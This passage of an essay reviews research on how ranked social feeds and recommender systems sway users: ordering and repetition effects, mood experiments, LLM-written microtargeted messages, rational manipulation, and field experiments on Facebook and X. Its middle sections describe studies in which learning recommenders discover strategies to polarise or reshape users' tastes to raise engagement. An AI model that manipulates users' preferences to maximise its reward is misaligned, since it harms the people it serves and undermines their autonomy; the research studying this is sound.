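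It is less clear that order itself changed anyone's mind. *This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered study in which the researchers fixed their plan in advance, suggests that it may not have. Exploratory analyses gave some support to a simpler explanation, that people adopt the majority view among the results they examine. This is consistent with ranking effects, since people will mostly read whichever side a ranking puts on top.

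These experiments give good evidence that order can sway people who have no settled view and nothing else to read. The much smaller effect in India suggests that order matters less when people already know the candidates. The experiments measured opinions straight after a single search, so the effects may have faded within hours.

### Repetition

Showing the same item again can mislead in a similar way. If Ruth reads one favourable report, her confidence should rise from 50 to 67 per cent. If the feed shows her that report three times, from three accounts and under different headlines, and she takes them for separate reports, her confidence will rise to 89 per cent.

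Repetition also influences people who don't keep track of it. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, review research on the "truth effect", the tendency to believe repeated information more than new information, even when it is false. In their own search experiment, run during the 2016 US presidential campaign, the reported increase in support for the favoured candidate rose from 14.3 per cent after one biased search to 22.6 per cent after three. On a simulated X feed, it rose from 49.7 to 69.1 per cent over three exposures.

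These figures use the measure that Zweig criticises, and in both experiments the third exposure added less than the second. The search experiment also doesn't isolate repetition, because two-thirds of the results in the second search were new, so the effect may have come from reading more one-sided evidence. Repetition can also help someone respond to her reasons, for example when a second flood warning reaches a person who ignored the first.

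### Inducing a mood and exploiting one

Timing matters partly because of mood. Graff considers it as bad for Sharely to make Alice dissatisfied before showing her the concert advert as to exploit an insecurity she already had, but researchers need different evidence for each. To show that feeds induce moods, they have to change what people see and measure how they feel. Showing that a platform exploits existing moods requires evidence that it can detect them and that the moods it detects affect what it shows.

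The best-known test of whether a feed can induce moods is an experiment on about 689,000 Facebook users, which Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published in 2014. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative ones. The differences were tiny, about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations.

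An average that small could hide larger effects on a few people, and the words someone posts are a rough guide to her mood. But Alice's story needs a much stronger effect than this experiment found. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) also object on ethical grounds that such experiments change what huge numbers of people see without anyone knowing the consequences. They studied Twitter users without changing their feeds, which avoids the ethical problem but makes it harder to tell whether posts alter people's moods or whether people in similar moods follow each other.

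In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting teenagers' moods. Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that it used anonymous, aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target adverts. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, contradicted this in her 2025 book *Careless People* and in sworn testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that April, saying that the company let advertisers target teenagers when they felt worthless. Facebook's parent company, Meta, rejects her account. The document alone doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns what Facebook could detect, not what advertisers did with it. Even if the denial is true, the risk may not be small, because an advertiser who learned from aggregated data that teenagers feel worst on Sunday evenings could choose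 to advertise then without knowing anything about a particular teenager.

### Does matching a message to a person work?

Most of the evidence suggests that fitting messages to people's profiles makes the messages only slightly more persuasive, if at all. If it made them far more persuasive, personalised feeds would be a much bigger threat than a newspaper's front page.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, tested political messages written by GPT-4 on 8,587 people. Some of the messages were tailored to the reader's own demographic and political details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive overall, in the statistical sense, than the general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *The Levers of Political Persuasion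 with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, which covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average, while how developers trained and prompted the models made much more difference.

Other results are more favourable to matching. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found that political adverts were somewhat more persuasive when matched to the reader's personality. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran short online debates with 900 people. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had details such as the person's age and politics, but only about as persuasive as humans without those details.

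Field results are mixed too. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of Facebook adverts before the 2018 elections in Texas. The adverts had almost no overall effect on turnout (−0.04 percentage points), but those about abortion raised it by 1.86 points among women in competitive districts. That could matter in a close race, although a result for one topic in one subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

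Most of these studies tested messages that somebody wrote or chose to fit a profile. A recommender system can try thousands of existing posts on a user and keep showing the kinds that work, so a null result for tailored messages doesn't rule out a larger effect from a feed. The null result is still evidence against the popular idea that a few facts about a person are enough to make her easy to persuade.

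### Good reasons that still mislead

In the cases so far, the problem came from what people failed to see, or from a mood. Mitchell and Douglas argue that rational persuasion can also wrong people, even when the arguments are good, and that the speed, reach and precision of online platforms make such wrongs more likely. On their account, persuasion is rational if the persuader intentionally changes someone's attitude only by giving her reasons, and she changes it because she recognises those reasons.

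In one of their examples, Daphne knows that a shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that nobody has mentioned a closure. Each statement is true and is evidence that the shop is open. If Charles walks there, he is acting on a false belief that Daphne meant him to form.

A second example concerns timing. Bertha is deciding whether to continue a pregnancy and wants to think it over alone before she asks for advice. The system infers her situation from her online activity and fills her feed with an influencer's arguments for one of the options. Even if the arguments are sound, Mitchell and Douglas think that the influencer has no standing to press them on her, and that pressing them so early makes it harder for her to decide for herself. The claim about autonomy seems right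 if the posts keep pulling her into a decision she had put off, but if she can easily ignore them, they are little more than an intrusion.

Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a political candidate, Peter, who has only honest, well-supported arguments and uses online targeting to show each voter the ones most likely to convince her. Mitchell draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation expect each other to be as informative as its purpose requires. If you tell a driver the station is at the end of the next road but not that the road is one-way, you mislead him, because he assumes you would have mentioned it. Peter's voters likewise assume they have seen roughly what he stands for.

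Peter might answer that campaign messages have to be short. Mitchell replies that Peter's campaign sends each voter many messages repeating the same few arguments, and could have used those messages to show her the rest. This seems correct whether or not targeting wins many votes. A voter who backs Peter without learning of a policy she would have hated has lost something even if he would have won anyway.

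In *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, Marin (2024) replies to Mitchell and Douglas by blaming the online environment. On that view, making the platform less toxic may matter more than policing the persuader.

### Rational manipulation

Hugh Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader with better motives than Daphne's. Anna is arguing with Bob about abortion. She knows some true facts about foetal development that Bob would count against her view. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she keeps quiet about them so that they won't lead him astray. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". It requires that:

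- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something
- she believes it is true and justified
- she knows of accurate information that Bob might take as important evidence against it
- she leaves it out because she fears it would mislead him
- Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to do this

Breakey thinks this wrongs Bob even if Anna is right about abortion. Bob hasn't agreed to hear an edited case, and Anna has put her judgement in place of his on a question he was trying to settle for himself. He may also drop his new belief, and stop trusting Anna, when he learns what she left out. Breakey argues that Bob's freedom to look things up doesn't excuse Anna, because Bob has no reason to look if he doesn't know that anything is missing.

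A ranker that maximises clicks doesn't fit this definition, because it isn't designed to persuade anyone of anything in particular. But platform staff could fit it if they quietly demoted accurate reports of a vaccine's side effects for fear that readers would wrongly refuse the vaccine. They would then be doing to millions of people what Anna does to Bob. Breakey suggests Twitter arguably did something like this during the Covid pandemic. He allows that suppression may be justified in rare emergencies, but doesn't think good consequences normally excuse it.

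### The reply that every editor selects

Defenders of feeds can object that if selection were enough to undermine autonomy, reading anything would undermine it. Every newspaper leaves out most of what happened that day, and every teacher and librarian selects. Even Epstein and Li, who worry about search engines more than most, concede that all search results are in some sense biased and that this makes them useful. A search engine that gave good and bad answers equal prominence would be worthless.

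Breakey's conditions excuse much of this. Emphasising the points one thinks most important isn't rational manipulation, and neither is leaving something out for lack of space. A writer with a wide audience can't address every reader's concerns. People also know that a salesman or a barrister will give them only one side, so they can look elsewhere for the other. By the same reasoning, Ruth has no complaint against a cycling site that shows her nothing about trams.

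But a personalised feed differs from a newspaper in ways that matter here. Everyone who buys the paper sees the same front page, so a rival or an annoyed reader can point out what it left out. Peter's voters each see a different campaign, and none of them can easily tell what the others saw. Editors also usually claim to choose what is important or interesting, and readers can hold them to it. A ranker that chooses by predicted response has no such standard, and it follows Noggle's rule that attention should go to what is relevant only when relevance happens to attract clicks. (Plenty of editors chase sales too, and the same criticism applies to them.)

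The editor's defence also relies on readers knowing what kind of selection they are getting. Many people now realise that their feeds follow their clicks, so it is harder to claim that they expect a neutral sample. Knowing this gives Ruth a reason to distrust the 89 per cent, but unless she knows the selection rule, she can't tell whether to replace it with 69, 50 or 20.

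## How ranking on clicks can misread and change what people want

Ruth learns little about trams from knowing that her feed follows her clicks. The platform may also learn little from her clicks about what she wants, for example when she watches four videos after deciding to go to bed. What she wants may depend partly on what the feed has already shown her. A system designed to get clicks can therefore get them either by learning her tastes or by changing them.

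### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves crisps, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. A host who sees only what people eat can't tell these cases apart, and a platform that measures only engagement has much the same problem.

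Their mathematical model assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. Any failure in the model therefore comes from treating behaviour as a sign of preference, not from pursuing advertising money.

The user in the model looks at one post after another. Her impulsive side reacts only to the post in front of her. Her reflective side thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as her real ones. Three numbers describe the posts:

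- **Value (v):** how much she gains from an average post while she still wants to be there.
- **Span (q):** the probability, after each post, that she still wants more.
- **Moreishness (p):** the probability that a post hooks her impulsive side, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

Each post also costs her W, the worth of whatever she would otherwise have been doing.

For the first part of a session she is glad to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post leaves her better off by v − W. Then her reflective side has had enough, but she can leave only when a post fails to hook her. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of those costs her W. Adding the two parts gives:

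Average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If her welfare would be negative, her reflective side keeps her off the platform altogether.

Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its posts (the numbers are invented).

| Posts on offer | q | p | Average session | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 posts | 10 |
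| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 posts | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 posts | 5 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 posts | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.92 | None | 0 |

The user's sessions double in length in both cases, but her welfare doubles if the posts stay interesting for longer and halves if they become more moreish. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. In the last row, a visit would average 16.5 posts and leave her 1.5 worse off than staying away, so she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its posts, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. As the posts became more moreish, the platform would see engagement rise steadily until she went "cold turkey".

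Increasing a feed's moreishness helps the user up to a point if the most moreish posts are also the best ones. Engagement can also mislead when nothing is moreish. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep a user watching when one short video would have taught her more. In the model, if the posts that maximise engagement aren't the best for the user, they must either be more moreish than the best ones or hold her interest for longer while giving her less. If no post is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, ranking by engagement serves her almost as well as possible.

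The model can be criticised for treating the reflective side as the real person without justifying this. Someone's plan to spend no time on amusing videos might be too strict, and her impulses might be a better guide. The model also assumes that she can predict fairly accurately what a visit will be worth to her, which new users probably can't. Even if both criticisms are right, engagement is still not an adequate measure of what she wants, because a platform would need other evidence to know whether to follow her plans or her impulses.

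One way to get such evidence is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with how long they stayed. The gap estimates how strongly the posts tempt people to keep scrolling. Minimising it would be a poor target, though, because the gap is also zero for a user who never opens the app.

### What users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's engagement ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered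 "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied for the newest-first tweets. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | 0.06 higher |
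| Wanted to see such tweets, political only | 0.18 lower |
| Anger expressed by the author, all topics | 0.47 higher |
| Anger expressed by the author, political only | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 higher |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | 0.17 worse |

Across all topics, people liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, so the audit doesn't support the view that the ranking mostly showed people things they didn't want. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones. Twitter's own experiments had nonetheless found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than without it. We would expect both results if reading angry political tweets made people want to read more of them.

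Other explanations are possible. People may tell researchers that they don't want to see angry tweets because it sounds better, or they may disapprove of a taste they don't really want to lose. A quick answer about a tweet also takes less reflection than an endorsed preference requires, but it is still better evidence of what someone endorses than whether they stopped to look. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats, and the audit covered only the top of the feed during one month.

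Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by these answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. This was an exploratory test with few tweets to choose from, but it suggests that ranking by what people say they want can also give them a one-sided view.

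A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a mismatch between X's ranked feed and users' broader values. (The lead author is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein of the search experiments.) In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts the participants followed, then measured which of those values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed.

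People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The average rank correlation between a person's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, but the correlation between their values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

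Replies may be part of the explanation. Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with how closely a post fitted people's values, but replies correlated much less well, and among Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply because they strongly dislike what they have read. Twitter's 2023 code weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so an angry reply could count as a strong sign that the person wanted more such posts.

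Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. Their data on individual behaviour are also limited. They cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only about 7 per cent of engagement. The posts that express a value are also not always the ones that serve it. Someone who cares deeply about nature, for example, might want to read arguments against protecting it.

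### A two-step example of changing a taste

The two-minds model holds a user's tastes fixed. To let them change, we can describe her by a *state*, which covers everything that affects how she will respond to the next item, including her interests, beliefs and mood. The chance that she clicks an item depends on her state, and the item may also change her state. The ranker chooses the sequence of items with the highest expected number of clicks.

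Suppose the system has to choose two videos in a row for one user. A hobby video gets 0.5 clicks on average, whatever she watched before it. An outrage video gets 0.4 on average if she hasn't seen one yet, and 0.8 if she has. These numbers are again invented.

| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby | Hobby | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Hobby | Outrage | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Outrage | Hobby | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
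| Outrage | Outrage | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A ranker that looks only one step ahead picks the hobby video, which has 0.5 expected clicks against 0.4 for outrage. Her taste hasn't changed, so it picks the hobby video again, for a total of 1.0. A ranker that plans both steps shows outrage twice, for a total of 1.2. It gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks on the first step but 0.3 more on the second, because the first outrage video changes what she likes to watch.

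A planner can learn to change people's tastes without being programmed to do so if, in its data, people who saw outrage yesterday click on more of it today, and its objective counts tomorrow's clicks. In this sense, the objective contains an incentive to influence people.

When a ranker plans further ahead, even a weak effect on what the user clicks can be worth pursuing. If it plans *n* videos, and one exposure raises the click rate for outrage to *x*, showing outrage throughout gets more clicks on average than showing hobby videos throughout whenever *x* is greater than 0.5 + 0.1/(*n* − 1). This means *x* must exceed 0.6 for two videos, but only 0.51 for eleven.

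Personalisation can have a similar effect. Suppose that one outrage video changes the taste of only 40 per cent of users. Showing everyone two outrage videos would then average 0.96 clicks, fewer than showing them hobby videos. But if the system could tell after the first video whose taste had changed, it could show those users more outrage and everyone else hobby videos. That would average 1.02 clicks, so starting everyone with an outrage video would get more clicks than showing only hobby videos.

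Ranking with a longer horizon can also protect users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less, so a ranker that counts later clicks has an incentive to avoid it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence users. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or benefits the system only later, but it can also hide the later downsides of influence that benefits the system immediately.

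### What researchers found with simulated users

Between 2019 and 2022, several groups used mathematical models and simulated users to study how far this problem might go.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system can predict clicks better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It might make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The researchers asked when a learning system will act on an incentive to do this. Such an incentive is "hidden" if the system learns as though it weren't there.

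In one of their deliberately simple tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gives a higher reward in the current round, while cooperating raises the reward available in the next. A learner designed to maximise only its current reward should always defect, so one that learns to cooperate is responding to the incentive to influence future rounds.

Ordinary training methods usually passed tests like this. They often failed when the researchers added population-based training, an outer procedure that runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still optimised only for immediate results, but this procedure kept the learners whose earlier behaviour had made their later task easier. In a toy recommender, it made simulated users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

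Even if a platform builds a ranker that looks only one step ahead, the process that selects and tunes the ranker could still reward changes in users' tastes. Instagram's automatic tuning of its weights against headline metrics is also a process of this kind, though it may not have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the toy recommender.

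Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that explicitly plan ahead. These systems use reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. Kasirzadeh and Evans define "user tampering" as changing a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement. In their simulation of a political feed, a standard learning method consistently learned to polarise users early on, because users then clicked more reliably on later posts that matched their new opinions.

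The method found this strategy by itself, but the researchers had built in the user behaviour that made it possible. Sparr (2022) explains in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* that the simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing views, an effect taken from a 2018 experiment on social media. If real users don't react this way, or react only slightly, the strategy would gain much less.

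Tastes can also change when a system doesn't plan. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) analysed how recommendations and interests shape each other. A slight liking for something leads to more of it, which strengthens the liking, and under some conditions the user's interests become extreme. A perfectly accurate model of the user often caused this quickly, because it recommended only what the user already liked. The best remedies they found were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new items at a steady rate or faster.

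So removing a ranker's incentive to change a user's tastes isn't enough to protect those tastes. The one-step ranker in the two-video example has no such incentive, but if each hobby video also made the user slightly keener on that hobby, the ranker could still narrow her interests to it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict such changes before a platform releases a new ranker. They trained a model on records of what past systems had shown people and what people had chosen, and used it to simulate how tastes would develop under a different system. They then scored each system's recommendations by the user's tastes at the time, by her starting tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations. Adding the last two scores to the training objective penalised systems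 for moving people far from either of those last two sets of tastes.

| System | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users ended up with material that their earlier selves would have found worthless. With the penalty, the planner matched those earlier tastes much better but lost about 30 per cent of its engagement, which a commercial platform would probably consider a large loss. These results come from a version in which the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users changed. When the planner had to learn from its own predictions of users, the penalty still helped about as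 much.

### How much of this happens on real platforms

Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that a planner could gain by changing people's tastes, and they warned that not every real setting would reward this. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. For a real feed to work like the two-video example, a small amount of exposure must change people's tastes enough that the clicks gained later outweigh those lost at first. The system, or the process that tunes it, must also count those later clicks and be able to find the link between them and the earlier exposure. Simulations can show what happens under these conditions, but not how often real feeds meet them.

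Some of the conditions are plausible. By the time Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote, Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning in its recommendations and YouTube had experimented with it. But a system that uses reinforcement learning hasn't necessarily found a profitable way to change people. It might instead have learned to avoid clickbait.

The newer audits provide more evidence of misreading than of change. Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single point in time, so they couldn't show whether Twitter had given anyone a taste for angry politics. Epstein and colleagues describe a possible loop in which people reply to posts that offend their values, see more of them and reply again. Such a loop could fill a feed with unwelcome posts without changing the person's values. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to vary what people see and find out what they want afterwards,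 and ideally how hard any new taste is to give up.

The evidence that engagement is a poor guide to some of what people want is currently stronger than the evidence that real feeds benefit by changing what people want.

### Which self should judge the change

Even if we could prove that a user's tastes had changed, we wouldn't know from that alone whether the change was bad. Suppose click rates did measure how much the user in the two-video example wants each kind of video. By her original taste, two outrage videos are worth 0.8 to her and two hobby videos are worth 1.0. By her later taste, the outrage videos are worth 1.6 and the hobby videos are still worth 1.0. She would therefore object to the planner if she judged it by her original taste, but approve of it by her later one.

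Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every set of preferences a person might come to have. They compare eight objectives a designer could give a system in such cases and find problems with all of them.

| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Her final ones | The system can ignore everything her earlier self objects to |
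| Her initial ones | She may stay stuck with preferences she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still change her |
| Hers at each moment, with no change allowed compared with doing nothing | Doing nothing may be almost all that the rule permits |
| Hers now, looking one step ahead | Some harmful influence still pays, and the system is less capable |
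| One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| All the sets she might have, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A system that ranks for long-term clicks resembles the one in the first row, because each click reflects what she wants at the time.

Using a person's earlier preferences as the standard has odd results. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. A system that serves those preferences will keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he starts to lose interest, it will select videos to draw him back, because it still uses his earlier preferences as the standard.

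Carroll and colleagues adapt another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition would encourage him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps pushing him to continue because it still serves his original ambition. Serving Derek's original preferences changes him and makes him miserable.

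The later self is no more reliable as a judge, because the influence may have produced her approval. The example of the woman with the narrowed self-image raised the same problem for Frankfurt.

We also can't judge a change in taste from the numbers alone. Suppose we replace the outrage videos with fado, which a listener clicks on 0.4 times at first and 0.8 times after hearing one song. The planner has the same incentive to change his taste, but most people would be happy for him. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how the change happened and what the person thinks of it.

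### Preferences about change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking what people want their preferences to be. They call these wants meta-preferences, which are much like second-order desires. For example, someone may dislike exercise and also dislike that about himself.

People have preferences about what they come to want and how they come to want it. Ashton and Franklin call these preference-change preferences, and they argue that a recommender should respect them. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushrooms would be changing him in a way he already wants. Another user might be glad to become more interested in politics by reading good reporting, but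 not by watching a quarrel every night before bed.

They suggest that a system able to predict an item's effect on a user might ask her permission before showing it, roughly as film ratings warn viewers about what is coming. It could also show her its guess that she likes 1970s musicals, for example, and let her say whether that is right.

This proposal deals with part of a problem with John Christman's test of autonomy, which is that the five o'clock videos may have shaped the early riser's verdict on them. The videos can't have shaped her verdict if we ask for it before she has seen any.

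But an answer given beforehand may be badly informed. If Netflix had asked Ellie House whether its suggestions could change how she saw herself, she might have said no and missed a discovery she was glad to make, though the question itself might have started her thinking. Most people have no settled view about most of the ways their tastes might change, and they would soon tire of being asked. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge the risk that a system could change someone's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her apparent consent. They regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how hard it would be to change them deliberately.

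Preferences about change therefore seem a better, though fallible, guide than either the earlier or the later taste alone. They carry most weight when a person held them before the change, understood roughly what it would involve, and still accepts how it came about. The man who came to love fado might meet all these conditions. The planner in the two-video example does not take such preferences into account, so it shows the same videos to a user who would have refused the change as to one who would have agreed to it.

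### Why forbidding all change fails

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They don't want a system to stop good arguments from changing people's minds. Forbidding feeds to change what anyone wants would be simpler, but if the rule meant keeping preferences as they are, a system would have to resist changes that came from friends, books or growing older.

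The rule might instead forbid only changes that wouldn't have happened without the system. Applying it would require knowing how the person would have developed otherwise. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in for this. Ashton and Franklin think the general idea is promising but random recommendations are a poor stand-in. Random posts also give people new interests, and a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Any comparison feed would influence people too, so the rule can only measure change against a feed that somebody has chosen.

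Carroll and colleagues considered a strict version of the rule, under which a system must leave people's preferences exactly as they would otherwise have been. In most of their examples, the only policy this permitted was doing nothing. Such a rule would exclude the French course that gradually makes Alice enjoy French, and a therapy chatbot could hardly do its job. It would also prevent a system from helping people lose a taste they don't want, such as a man who wishes he cared less about celebrity quarrels.

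Removing the incentive is more promising, because the system is no longer rewarded for changing what people want, but change is not forbidden. Designers would still have to watch for the loops that Jiang and colleagues describe, in which tastes narrow even though the system isn't rewarded for narrowing them. They would also have to decide which of the remaining changes are acceptable, which requires knowing what users think about being changed.

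## What field experiments show about feeds and attitudes

We need to know how feeds change users before we can decide which changes are acceptable. Several research teams have tried to measure these changes by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Random assignment matters because people who choose a ranked feed may already differ from people who avoid one.

Most of these experiments measured political attitudes, especially affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's ranking picked left readers angrier and colder towards the other side. This gave reason to expect an effect, though reactions to single tweets may not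 add up to a lasting attitude.

### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) describes an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual ranked one. The chronological feed reduced engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

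*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists other experiments on Meta's platforms with similar results. These experiments cut back reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts, and none of these changes measurably affected political attitudes.

Ranking may influence political views even if switching to a chronological feed doesn't change them. The people who switched in the experiments had been using a ranked feed until then, and if the ranking had already changed their views, a spell without it might not change them back.

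### Switching it on and off on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, and the reverse. In July 2023 they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Users could choose between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and the ranked "For you" feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. About three-quarters were on the ranked feed, which was the default.

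The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the ranked feed. About half of each group had to switch, and the researchers compared them with people in the same group who kept their original feed.

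The table shows the differences in percentage points. All the differences in the first column are statistically significant except the one for activist accounts, and none in the second column are.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching the ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
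| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist account | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The average score for Republican-aligned issues, which included inflation, immigration and crime, rose from 37.8 to 42.5 per cent. The estimate of this 4.7-point rise is fairly imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.7 to 8.7 points. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the ranking on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved the index by only 0.02. The result for switching off comes from about three times as many people, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

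Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarisation, with fairly precise estimates very close to zero (−0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to change much in a few weeks. People may change their minds about a war or an investigation without changing how they feel about the two parties. Most of the change in opinion came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

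### Following new accounts and keeping them

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal ones. It had 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations.

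People who switched to this feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. On this explanation, switching the ranking off has little effect because people still follow the accounts they found through it.

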